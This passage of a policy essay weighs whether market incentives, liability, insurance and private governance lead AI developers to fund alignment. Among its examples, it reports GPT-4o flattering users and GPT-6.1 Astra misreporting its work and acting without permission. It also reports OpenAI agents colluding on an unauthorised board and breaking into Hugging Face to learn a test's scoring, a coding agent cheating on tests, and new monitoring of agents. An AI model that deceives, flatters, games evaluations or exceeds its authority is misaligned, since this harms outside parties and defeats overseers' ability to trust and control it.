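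Akerlof noted that sellers have ways around the problem, including guarantees and brand names. A brand reassures buyers because the company would suffer if it damaged its reputation. Suppose skipping a piece of alignment work saves a developer s, customers find out with probability d, and the discovery would cost the developer V in future profits. On commercial grounds alone, the developer does the work if dV exceeds s.

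For an error that the customer sees, such as a wrong delivery charge, d is close to 1. The developer will fix the error unless the fix costs more than the customer's future business is worth. Sacks and Zuckerberg have this case in mind, and they are right about it.

Flattery is harder for the market to correct because customers notice and enjoy it. A user who hears that his business plan is brilliant may rate the answer highly and come back the next day. The developer then gains by leaving the flattery in, at least until the business fails and the user blames the advice.

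Misbehaviour that appears only in rare or unobserved conditions has a d close to zero. A large company might still fund alignment work for commercial reasons. If the work costs $20 million and discovery would cost $10 billion, the work pays for itself whenever the chance of discovery is above 1 in 500. But if an agent cheats only where nobody looks, the chance could be lower than that, and the developer may not know about the cheating either. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that emergent capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Unlike the car owners in Akerlof's paper, who knew the quality of what they were selling, a developer has to pay to find out whether its model misbehaves, and the findings may oblige it to delay a product.

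Buyers can learn only so much from what developers publish about their own tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They want independent auditors to see confidential records, but they think audits that could rule out serious deception by a company are not yet feasible. Dean Ball is one of the paper's many listed authors, which did not commit him to every claim in it, but the diagnosis fits his view that markets have limits.

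### Reasons to expect customers to pay

The best reply for the market is that V is enormous. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 14 times the figure for the same period in 2025. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Customers from a year earlier were, as a group, now spending about nine times as much. A company that depends on such repeat business has a lot to lose if customers stop trusting it.

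The New Republic reports that two business clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Customers that large can run their own long trials or demand confidential test results, which an individual subscriber cannot do.

Businesses may also pay for predictability itself. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, express this with a formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment in AI:

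RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, which measures how widely it might vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. Suppose a bank with a λ of 0.5 is choosing between two agents. The first is expected to earn it $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $6 million, so its value to the bank is $7 million. The second is expected to earn $9 million, with a standard deviation of $2 million, so its value is $8 million. The bank should choose the steadier agent and pay more for it.

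According to Tomei and colleagues, uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to the use of AI in large companies, and some suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to maintain sales. An indemnity is a modern form of Akerlof's guarantee, by which the supplier shows it is confident enough to cover the buyer's losses. But it covers only losses that come to light, and the bank can't quantify variation it has never observed. Tomei and colleagues add that companies tend to underestimate risk when enthusiasm for AI is high, and they do not claim that market forces alone will protect society.

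Developers advertise safety. In a sales sheet, Anthropic promises business customers "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines", and quotes a manager at the software company GitLab who praises its model, Claude, for avoiding unsafe or deceptive behaviour. A Fortune profile of Dario Amodei has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". The sales sheet is good evidence that Anthropic thinks its customers care about safety. It is slightly awkward evidence for the tech right's argument about markets, though, because customers worry about regulatory fines only where there are regulations.

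Volvo is a well-known example of a company that made money from safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) tells its story alongside a less famous one about Ford. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 as part of a safety campaign that its executive Robert McNamara championed. The campaign gave Ford no advantage, and Henry Ford II reportedly complained that McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Three years later Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard and let its competitors copy the design. Volvo became one of the industry's most recognised brands, and it says seat belts have saved more than a million lives.

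Volvo's success is evidence that customers will sometimes pay for safety. It built a reputation on seat belts, even though few drivers ever learn whether their own belt works. But a buyer can see the belt in the showroom, crash statistics show how well belts work, and the belt protects the person who pays for the car. A buyer can't look at an AI agent and see whether it is honest when nobody is checking. Ford's experience also suggests that demand is uncertain even for a visible safety feature, since Ford and Volvo sold seat belts within three years of each other with very different results. And federal law required belts in new cars nine years after Volvo's decision, so the example can't show how far they would have spread through the market alone. Arbel himself takes the example as a reason for government to reward safety with tax credits and contracts.

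Sacks makes the stronger claim that the market already punishes models that misbehave. The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test, because OpenAI disclosed then that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which should have made customers warier of OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others. He blames the practical quality of its models, because people disliked several versions of Claude and found OpenAI's Astra impressive. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months and both companies had reported security incidents. But if customers punished OpenAI for the break-in, the effect was too small to show, perhaps because the system its agents broke into wasn't theirs.

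### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users. In its two accounts of the episode, the company was unusually candid about how it weighed customers' opinions against those of its staff.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, some for whether an answer is correct or safe and others for whether users like it. The April update to ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week at the time, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A shorter account,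 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback.

Two results favoured releasing the model. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and those with the new version seemed to like it.

The warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before launch. Some said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and had researchers working on related subjects, but its launch process included no test for it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested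 for deception and invented facts, but used those tests more to follow its general progress than to block a release.

OpenAI chose its users' approval over its testers' unease, a decision it now agrees was wrong. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday, then monitored usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

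Opponents of regulation can fairly point out that OpenAI corrected a serious fault within a week, and that neither of its accounts mentions pressure from a regulator. User feedback contributed to both the release and the reversal. But this flattery was blatant, and a model made only slightly more agreeable would have pleased the same users in the same A/B test and drawn far fewer complaints. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and it had no launch test that could have shown whether an earlier one had made the model slightly more flattering.

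To reduce sycophancy, OpenAI promised to test for it before each launch, and to treat deception, unreliability and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A company that wants to keep its customers for years might well do all this for profit, but it still meant giving less weight to what customers said they liked.

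### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the kind of fault that the company had promised to start treating as a reason to block a launch. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. The model was due in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says OpenAI had intended it for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

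The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than its immediate predecessor, and its accounts to users of what it had and hadn't done were not always truthful. It also tended more to exceed its authority by continuing without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

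Jain said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade off". OpenAI wants an agent that stays within its instructions but doesn't give up as soon as a task becomes difficult, a fault the company calls laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but more likely to overstep its instructions. The persistence that customers pay for can turn into disobedience when the agent meets an obstacle, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment always makes a better product.

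OpenAI's only stated motive is that the model fell short of the company's standards for safety and alignment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds Jain's remark that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Other motives are possible. A business has little use for an agent that misreports its own work, so the decision could have been ordinary quality control. OpenAI was also under scrutiny for a series of break-ins by its agents, and Sam Altman had just endorsed calls for a slower pace of development, so releasing a more deceptive model that month would have been embarrassing. The reports don't establish that any of these considerations was decisive.

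The decision did hurt OpenAI, because it became public a day before the company's annual conference for software developers. OpenAI is trying to win these customers from Anthropic and has often presented new products to them. But the harm was limited. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 17 November, less than two months after the cancellation. OpenAI promoted it for complex professional projects and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of office work at a fraction of the cost. It also said that the model's slides and spreadsheets followed the user's directions more closely. Bloomberg's account does not mention how the new model scored for deception, which customers would probably be slower to notice than a badly formatted spreadsheet.

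This is one of the better examples for the market's defenders. A company under heavy competitive pressure found a fault before its customers did and gave up a release because of it, though no law required it to. But many customers would eventually have discovered this fault, since people find out when an agent claims to have finished work it never did.

The standard Jain described also applies to models OpenAI sells. Many of the publicly known break-ins involved internal models that the company never planned to release, so customers could not refuse to buy them. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should examine how a company uses AI internally as well as the products it offers.

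### What companies spend without being told to

No reliable public figure shows how much the leading developers spend on alignment. Brundage and colleagues say auditors would need to see confidential information, including how developers divide their computing power. A few figures are public, but each needs careful interpretation.

| Figure | Date | Where it comes from | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
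| 20% of OpenAI's computing power "secured to date" for its safety team | 2023 | OpenAI's own pledge | What the team received |
| 1% to 2% for the same team | Published in April 2026 | Arbel, who gives no method | Which total this is a share of |
| About 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | August 2026 | Anthropic's own announcement | How many worked on these before, or on alignment |
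| $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, as The Indian Express reports it | How much of it paid for safety work |

OpenAI's pledge is the most famous of these. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to Superalignment, a new team meant to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Arbel says the company later left the team with only 1 to 2%.

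The two percentages may not be directly comparable. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, a fixed amount, and gave itself four years to deliver it. If its total later grew tenfold, OpenAI could have kept the pledge by providing only 2% of the new total. But it disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, which leaves little time for that much growth. Arbel is probably right to treat the promise as broken, though his figure is second-hand.

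Counting staff is also an imperfect way to measure work on alignment. The 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy in August 2026 represent a substantial voluntary expense, but the figure doesn't show what share of its staff they were, and none of the three subjects is alignment. Security comes closest in importance, because a thief who copied a model could remove its safeguards. Any large business asks its software suppliers about reliability and privacy. Job titles may also be a poor guide to the work, since an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions could count as working on alignment, on the product or on both.

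Staff numbers may soon become an even worse guide. Anthropic has developed AI agents that do alignment research, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described in August 2026. If such agents take over much of the experimental work, a company could expand its alignment research without hiring anyone. The expense would appear as computing power, together with the cost of serving customers and training new models. It would also be hard to judge what the research was worth. People would still have to check the agents' findings, because an agent rewarded for good test results might cheat, as the retailer's coding agent did.

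The number of papers a company publishes is also inconclusive. Arbel observes that a developer that sees safety as a commercial advantage has an incentive to keep its discoveries to itself. If the tech right is correct that alignment sells, companies will do more alignment work than they publish, and the gap will grow as the work becomes more valuable.

Anthropic's spending is also poor evidence about market incentives. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It is therefore hard to tell whether such a company expects to profit when it pays for alignment. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to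 bear real costs for safety. On this one critic's reading, Anthropic is less open with investors about what safety will cost them than its sales sheet is with customers about the money safety will save them.

Alignment is underfunded if another dollar spent on it would prevent more than a dollar's worth of expected harm, no matter who would have suffered the harm. Even an accurate figure for alignment's share of spending would not settle this. RLHF, for example, made GPT-3 a far better product for a tiny fraction of the original computing cost. Whether a small share is plenty or a fifth is too little therefore depends partly on how much the best methods cost. If capable researchers are scarcer than computer chips, extra computing power would achieve nothing.

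Arbel's own argument avoids this problem. He thinks AI companies have the money, but that their research directors assign the next team of engineers or cluster of chips to making models more capable, as drug companies once neglected rare diseases while having plenty of money for common ones. Confirming this would require finding worthwhile alignment projects that a company had turned down.

### Whether the money follows what buyers can see

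If companies paid for alignment mainly because of customers, they would spend first on the faults customers notice. Some of the record fits this pattern. Anthropic assigned the 150 engineers to subjects that business customers ask about. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on systems that did not yet exist and served no particular customer, lost its resources and was then disbanded. Arbel proposes a tax credit for buyers of AI services certified for qualities that he thinks the market doesn't fully price. His examples, hardly any of which an ordinary customer could observe, are resistance to deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims), resistance to manipulation by hostile users, safeguards against misuse, and reasoning that people can interpret.

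But in 2025, OpenAI checked its most advanced models for the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which few customers would ever encounter. These safety tests could stop a launch, while invented facts, which users encounter all the time, normally could not. Running tests costs far less than training a model, so this is better evidence of the company's priorities than of its budget. Still, a company that cared only about visible quality would have done the opposite. Customers also can't readily inspect anything close to Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers, and The Indian Express reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

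These efforts were voluntary, which lends some support to the case against mandates. But companies may spend voluntarily for reasons other than market pressure. Executives and staff may believe the technology is dangerous, the company's charter may commit it to some public purpose, or its lawyers may fear lawsuits and new legislation. Funding that rests on leaders' convictions can disappear when they change their minds or leave, and any that depends on the threat of legislation would be at risk if the tech right succeeded in removing that threat.

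The break-ins of 2026 fit the prediction better. Mint reports that OpenAI introduced a new system for monitoring its agents and began requiring its engineers to use stronger safeguards when testing them. The monitoring seems to work, since it flagged a later incident within 15 minutes. OpenAI could have paid for it earlier, but it introduced the new measures in a year when outsiders had begun finding its agents in their systems. These outsiders included Hugging Face, the Australian government and the United Nations, which did not have to be OpenAI customers to be affected.

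## Harms too large for the firm that causes them

If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, that company may never have bought anything from the agent's developer, so it can't take its business elsewhere as a dissatisfied customer could. Economists call its loss an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the parties to the transaction therefore don't consider.

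In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor, contrasts AI with the products that Underwriters Laboratories certifies. Manufacturers pay the laboratory to test their goods, which could encourage leniency, but buyers want strict tests because they are usually the people a product might hurt. Much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who neither make it nor use it, so Weil concludes that customer demand is too weak to bring about enough investment in safety.

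The traditional answer is to let the victims sue. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it does to strangers has a financial reason to prevent that harm, as long as it can afford to pay.

### What a firm can lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when a party is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay in full the damages it legally owes. Someone with $30,000 in assets loses the same amount whether a court awards the victim $30,000 or $100,000, so the larger award deters no more than the smaller one.

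Shavell's model is short. Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, L the harm an accident would do, and y the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)L

But a firm that must pay for every accident it causes can lose no more than y. If it cares only about its average result, it minimises

x + p(x)y

When a firm's assets, y, are smaller than the harm it could cause, L, an extra dollar of care saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little on care. It also takes on ventures that it should leave alone. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than its assets. An AI developer likewise decides how carefully to train a model and whether to train it at all.

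Dean Ball accepts that the problem applies to AI. In spring 2026 he wrote that "market actors do not have great incentives to protect against catastrophic risks" (quoted in Baker, 2026, *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*). He imagined somebody using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth only $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount would take it far past insolvency.

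Dean Ball is more hopeful about alignment. In *2023*, an essay from the same spring, he compares it to a car's powertrain rather than its airbags. He thinks it is reasonable to bet that markets will reward better alignment, because people who let a model act for them have to trust its judgment. He also expects malicious uses of AI, some of which might be catastrophic. These views are compatible, because a model that follows instructions faithfully is more useful to criminals as well as to honest customers.

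Ball's $5 trillion would be an extraordinary amount of damage for a cyberattack. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack on the grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage, a fiftieth of Ball's figure. Even that attack would be some ten thousand times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. A pandemic could reach $5 trillion more easily. Lawfare cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

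Baker supposes the $5 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The expected loss to society is then $500 million. The company's owners can lose at most their $800 billion, so their expected loss is $80 million, or 16% of the total.

Baker puts the company's expected loss lower still, at $40 million. He assumes that a $400 billion claim would bankrupt the company, because much of its market value is goodwill, and he caps the loss at that amount. But this confuses what the victims may recover, $400 billion, with what the owners would lose, which is shares worth $800 billion. The $80 million is therefore the better guide to how careful the company will be, and the $40 million is closer to what the victims can expect to receive.

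Neither figure is a prediction of what the company will spend, because the first safety measures usually achieve the most. Baker adds a curve to allow for this. His numbers imply that every $20 million of spending cuts the chance of disaster by nine-tenths, and the company goes on spending until another dollar would save it less than a dollar. Applying the curve to all three stakes gives these results:

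| Expected loss that guides the decision | Spending on safety | Expected harm to society that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million (Baker's cap) | $13.3 million | $109 million |
| $80 million (the owners' whole stake) | $19.3 million | $54 million |
| $500 million (society's loss) | $35.2 million | $8.7 million |

(Baker gives the remaining harm in the top row as $122 million, but his other figures imply $109 million.)

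A company with $80 million at stake would spend more than half of what society would want it to. So, as Baker argues, Ball's conclusion that companies have "little incentive" to avoid a catastrophe is too strong for this case. But the company would still spend $16 million less than society would want, which would make the expected harm about six times as high as it would be with the full amount.

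For rarer disasters, the company may do nothing. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the same curve would justify about $15 million of spending, but the company would have only $8 million at stake and would spend nothing. This agrees with Shavell's model, in which a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

Both calculations leave out some reasons for caution. Reputation adds little when a disaster would bankrupt the company, because the $800 billion already includes the profits that investors expect a good name to bring. It matters more for harms the company would survive. Managers can lose more than their shares. A disaster could end their careers or put them in prison, and an engineered pandemic would threaten them like everybody else. Shavell thinks the fear of prison might move people who would take no care if only their assets were at risk, although criminal punishment is costly to society.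 The calculations also omit the sales a company may lose to faster rivals while it works on safety, which give it a reason to be less careful.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A far smaller harm to a third party actually occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a brief independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

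The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to its incident report, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on the 20th, four days after the disclosure. The first costs fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test. Compensation from OpenAI could reduce that externality afterwards, but it could have made OpenAI run the test more carefully only if OpenAI had expected to pay.

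OpenAI bore some costs itself, because it paused some of its training and paid for the new monitoring and safeguards. A company that size could presumably have paid for the damage, so an inability to pay can't explain why it hadn't taken such precautions sooner. Being judgment-proof, or unable to pay for the harm one causes, is a problem of very large harms, so the failure to prevent smaller ones needs another explanation.

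Perhaps companies don't expect victims to collect. Suppose a break-in costs an outside victim $100 million, and the victim has a one in four chance of identifying the AI's developer, suing and winning. The developer then has reason to count the harm as only $25 million, even if it could pay the full amount. Hugging Face had technical expertise, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. A hospital might never find out whose agents had been in its network.

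The law can be effective on this scale when victims can trace the harm. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a data breach at Equifax, a consumer credit firm. The company faced $221.5 million in short-term costs, legal settlements of $575 million to $700 million, and at least $1 billion for court-ordered security improvements. Equifax could pay and stay in business, and a firm that expects to survive paying damages has good reason to care how large they are.

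Weil thinks preventing harms of this size would also help prevent the largest ones. The attack on Hugging Face revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment, and he says the worst scenarios would involve the same failures. Ball made a similar argument about the safeguards at issue in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Both arguments are plausible, but a developer could keep its agents inside the test environment and still sell a model that helps a customer build a weapon.

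### Lawsuits

David Sacks would rely on product liability to discipline AI companies. How well that works depends partly on the rule courts apply. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell shows that negligence gives a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause a stronger incentive to take care, because adequate care frees it from liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely.

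Baker's curve can show how much difference this makes. Adequate care costs $35.2 million. A negligent company worth $800 billion spends $19.3 million on care and faces an expected loss of $8.7 million, a total of $28 million, so negligence is cheaper. For a company worth about $1.84 trillion, negligence and adequate care would cost the same. Any larger company would choose adequate care, even if it could pay for little more than a third of the harm. Under strict liability, a company would have to be worth the full $5 trillion to take as much care.

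But a negligence rule works this well only if the court knows what adequate care is, and nobody has settled that for training or containing an advanced model. If a court sets the standard too low, a company can meet it cheaply and owe nothing for a disaster it causes.

Weil proposes that when a company causes a harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should make it pay punitive damages that reflect the disaster it risked. Suppose the same carelessness causes a thousand $50 million break-ins for every $5 trillion catastrophe. Courts could charge for the catastrophe in advance by adding $5 billion to the damages for each break-in, which a company worth $800 billion could pay.

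The idea avoids the limit set by a company's assets, but it conflicts with a legal limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual damages, and in this example they would be a hundred times the actual damages. A court would also need to estimate how many break-ins occur for each catastrophe, without any past catastrophes to base the estimate on.

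Ball told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". Reacting afterwards is reasonable for harms that a country can survive and learn from, but it works much less well for catastrophes. The same is true of lawsuits. Weil accepts that some disasters would leave the legal system unable to function, so no court could enforce an award of any size.

### Insurance

An insurer could pay a larger court judgment than the developer could. It would also have a reason to check the developer's precautions, because it would lose money if it underestimated the risk. Weil points out that insurers helped develop the inspection of boilers and pressure vessels. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers who wanted honest assessments of electricity.

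A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily, though. If Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000, insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. In Ball's example, fairly priced cover for the whole $5 trillion would cost $500 million, of which $420 million would protect people other than the company's owners.

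Weil would therefore make liability insurance compulsory for developers of the most advanced models. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, while the insurers would judge the technology. They could base premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how the developer releases its models, and charge more where the risk was hard to assess. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A major new training run, or a decision to release a model for anyone to download, would trigger a new assessment.

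The law would require firms to buy insurance, but the insurer's contract would set the safety conditions, so this would not quite be a mandate in the usual sense. The plan might suit people who object to mandates because officials don't understand AI, but not those who object to the compulsion itself.

Whether compulsory insurance made companies safer would depend on what insurers could observe. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads to the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful a company is and set their prices accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company takes no care, because the insurer pays for its accidents. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) reaches the same broad conclusion. An AI insurer could check whether a developer isolates its tests, monitors its agents and guards its models against theft. Checking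 whether a model behaves differently when nobody is watching would be much harder, so compulsory insurance could improve containment while weakening the incentive to work on hidden misalignment. Requiring companies to keep bearing part of each loss, as Weil insists, would reduce that danger.

Trout (2026), who works for a company that insures AI, reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that AI-related losses are mounting, that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, and that specialist insurers and start-ups are filling the gaps. Weil notes that other insurers are expanding their AI coverage. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's cover losses from chatbot errors. These policies mostly cover ordinary failures that customers notice.

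CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns mainly that businesses may put off using AI agents if they can't insure themselves against the agents' mistakes. But a developer without insurance still has its own assets at risk, so on Shavell's analysis it may be more careful than one with a generous policy from an insurer that can't check its work.

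Even willing insurers couldn't cover Ball's catastrophe. The federal programme for terrorism insurance caps total payments at $100 billion a year. If insurers put up that much for a single AI developer worth $800 billion, the developer and its insurers could together pay $900 billion of a $5 trillion judgment, or 18% of the harm instead of 16%. Weil accepts that very unlikely disasters would barely affect premiums, because the insurer couldn't pay the full damages either, and he wants targeted public oversight for those risks. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. A backstop would help compensate victims, but it would deter carelessness only if the government charged riskier developers more for it.

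### Catastrophe bonds and shared liability

Capital markets have more money than insurers. Investors in a catastrophe bond receive interest in ordinary years and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* applies the idea to AI developers. Each developer would pay a base interest rate plus a surcharge that depended on its safety practices, as measured by an independent Catastrophic Risk Index.

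If the surcharge were 1% for the safest companies and 4% for the most dangerous, a developer with $10 billion of these bonds would save $300 million a year by moving from the bottom of the index to the top. That is far more than the $35.2 million that adequate care costs on Baker's curve, and the developer would save it every year whether or not a disaster happened. A bond much smaller than the possible harm could therefore still have a large effect on behaviour.

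The bonds would depend heavily on the index, whose compiler would need access to developers' confidential records and enough independence to give a large company a bad score. The bond contract would also have to specify which disasters counted and how to establish that AI had caused them. Even then, developers have no obvious commercial reason to issue such bonds. They would be paying interest to protect strangers from losses that those strangers would otherwise bear if the developer went bankrupt. The same problem discourages developers from buying insurance.

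Another proposal, shared residual liability, would make the other leading developers cover part of the shortfall if one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay. Similarly, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an accident at one American nuclear reactor can lead to charges on every licensed reactor. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that shared liability would encourage AI companies to monitor one another, since each would have a financial interest in the others' conduct. They would also have more reason to share tools that make models safer.

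A pool of five companies worth $800 billion each could, on paper, cover $4 trillion of the $5 trillion harm Ball describes. But investors would probably sell shares in all five after an AI catastrophe, so the pool would shrink just as the victims needed it.

The larger pool also changes incentives only indirectly. A company that causes the catastrophe loses everything with or without the scheme, so its own stake is still $80 million and only its rivals' stakes change. Those rivals could make the company safer only if they could see inside it and had some power over it, and competitors do not usually show one another their unreleased models. Careful companies would also object to paying for careless ones, so a law would have to make them join.

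### Private governance

Ball's own proposal, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relies more on inspection than on money. Bodies now usually called independent verification organisations would certify developers that chose to join, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

Ball gives his reasons in *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Nobody yet knows how to formally evaluate the safety or reliability of AI systems, and he thinks governments should generally avoid pursuing goals they can't define. The rules will need frequent revision and will differ between industries. Governments have good reason to change rules slowly, because they can imprison people and seize property, and citizens need to know in advance what the law forbids. Private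 bodies have no such powers, so they can experiment more freely. Ball admits the approach requires the public to trust the AI field to help govern itself. He calls this a risk worth taking, and it is one reason he wants transparency rules and government oversight.

*Liability for Misuse of Models*, a forum post about Dean Ball's proposal for private AI governance, notes that Ball has cited FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, as a precedent. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports the overall vision as long as market incentives continue to shape the technology's development, but he sees limits to it for the most transformative systems.

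The legal protection creates a difficulty in Ball's own example, because a criminal's $5 trillion cyberattack would be customer misuse. A certified Anthropic could not be sued for it, so the $80 million that had encouraged it to be careful would disappear. Its reason for caution would then be the wish to keep its certificate, and the certificate would have to demand the right precautions. On Baker's curve, a certificate that required adequate care would cost $35.2 million, while staying outside and being less careful would cost $28 million. The company would join only if protection from other lawsuits, or a better reputation, were worth at least another $7 million. The private bodies could attract it by asking for less, but society would then get less care. (The protection would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, where no customer was involved.)

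Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts that the scheme would avoid state control. The verifiers would need licences, access to companies' proprietary systems, and the power to demand information and to suspend or revoke certificates. He concludes that the model keeps state oversight but reorganises it around new intermediaries. He would prefer clear rules against particular kinds of misuse, possibly with identity checks for access to the most dangerous capabilities, and wide use of AI for defence. Stout is on the same side of politics as Ball, so not everyone who dislikes regulation sees private governance as the alternative.

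Stout and Weil also both worry that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, as issuers of securities chose and paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for one that is. The usual answer is that the government would revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. Weil replies that the government would need enough expertise to question their technical judgments, and its lack of that expertise was the main reason for using private verifiers. His objection is serious, but it applies less to a body that sees every developer's records and whose fees come from a common fund.

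### Which of the new laws are mandates

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. Ball, who backed California's SB 53, now points to similar transparency rules in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to The Cognitive Revolution. He is less happy with some other state laws, such as Illinois's ban on AI mental-health services.

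SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, but large developers must also follow the risk frameworks they publish. This requirement creates real legal obligations for a company with an ambitious framework, but very few for one with a vague framework.

California's SB 813 closely resembles Ball's private governance. As Weil describes it, developers could earn protection from lawsuits by meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Weil wrote in late July 2026 that the bill had failed that session, but a September report said it had become law. A second California measure, AB 1405, would in its original form require people who audit AI systems to register with the state and follow rules of conduct.

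Weil also describes a law in Connecticut and a bill in Congress that use independent verifiers in different ways.

| Measure | What it does | Does it make safety work a legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
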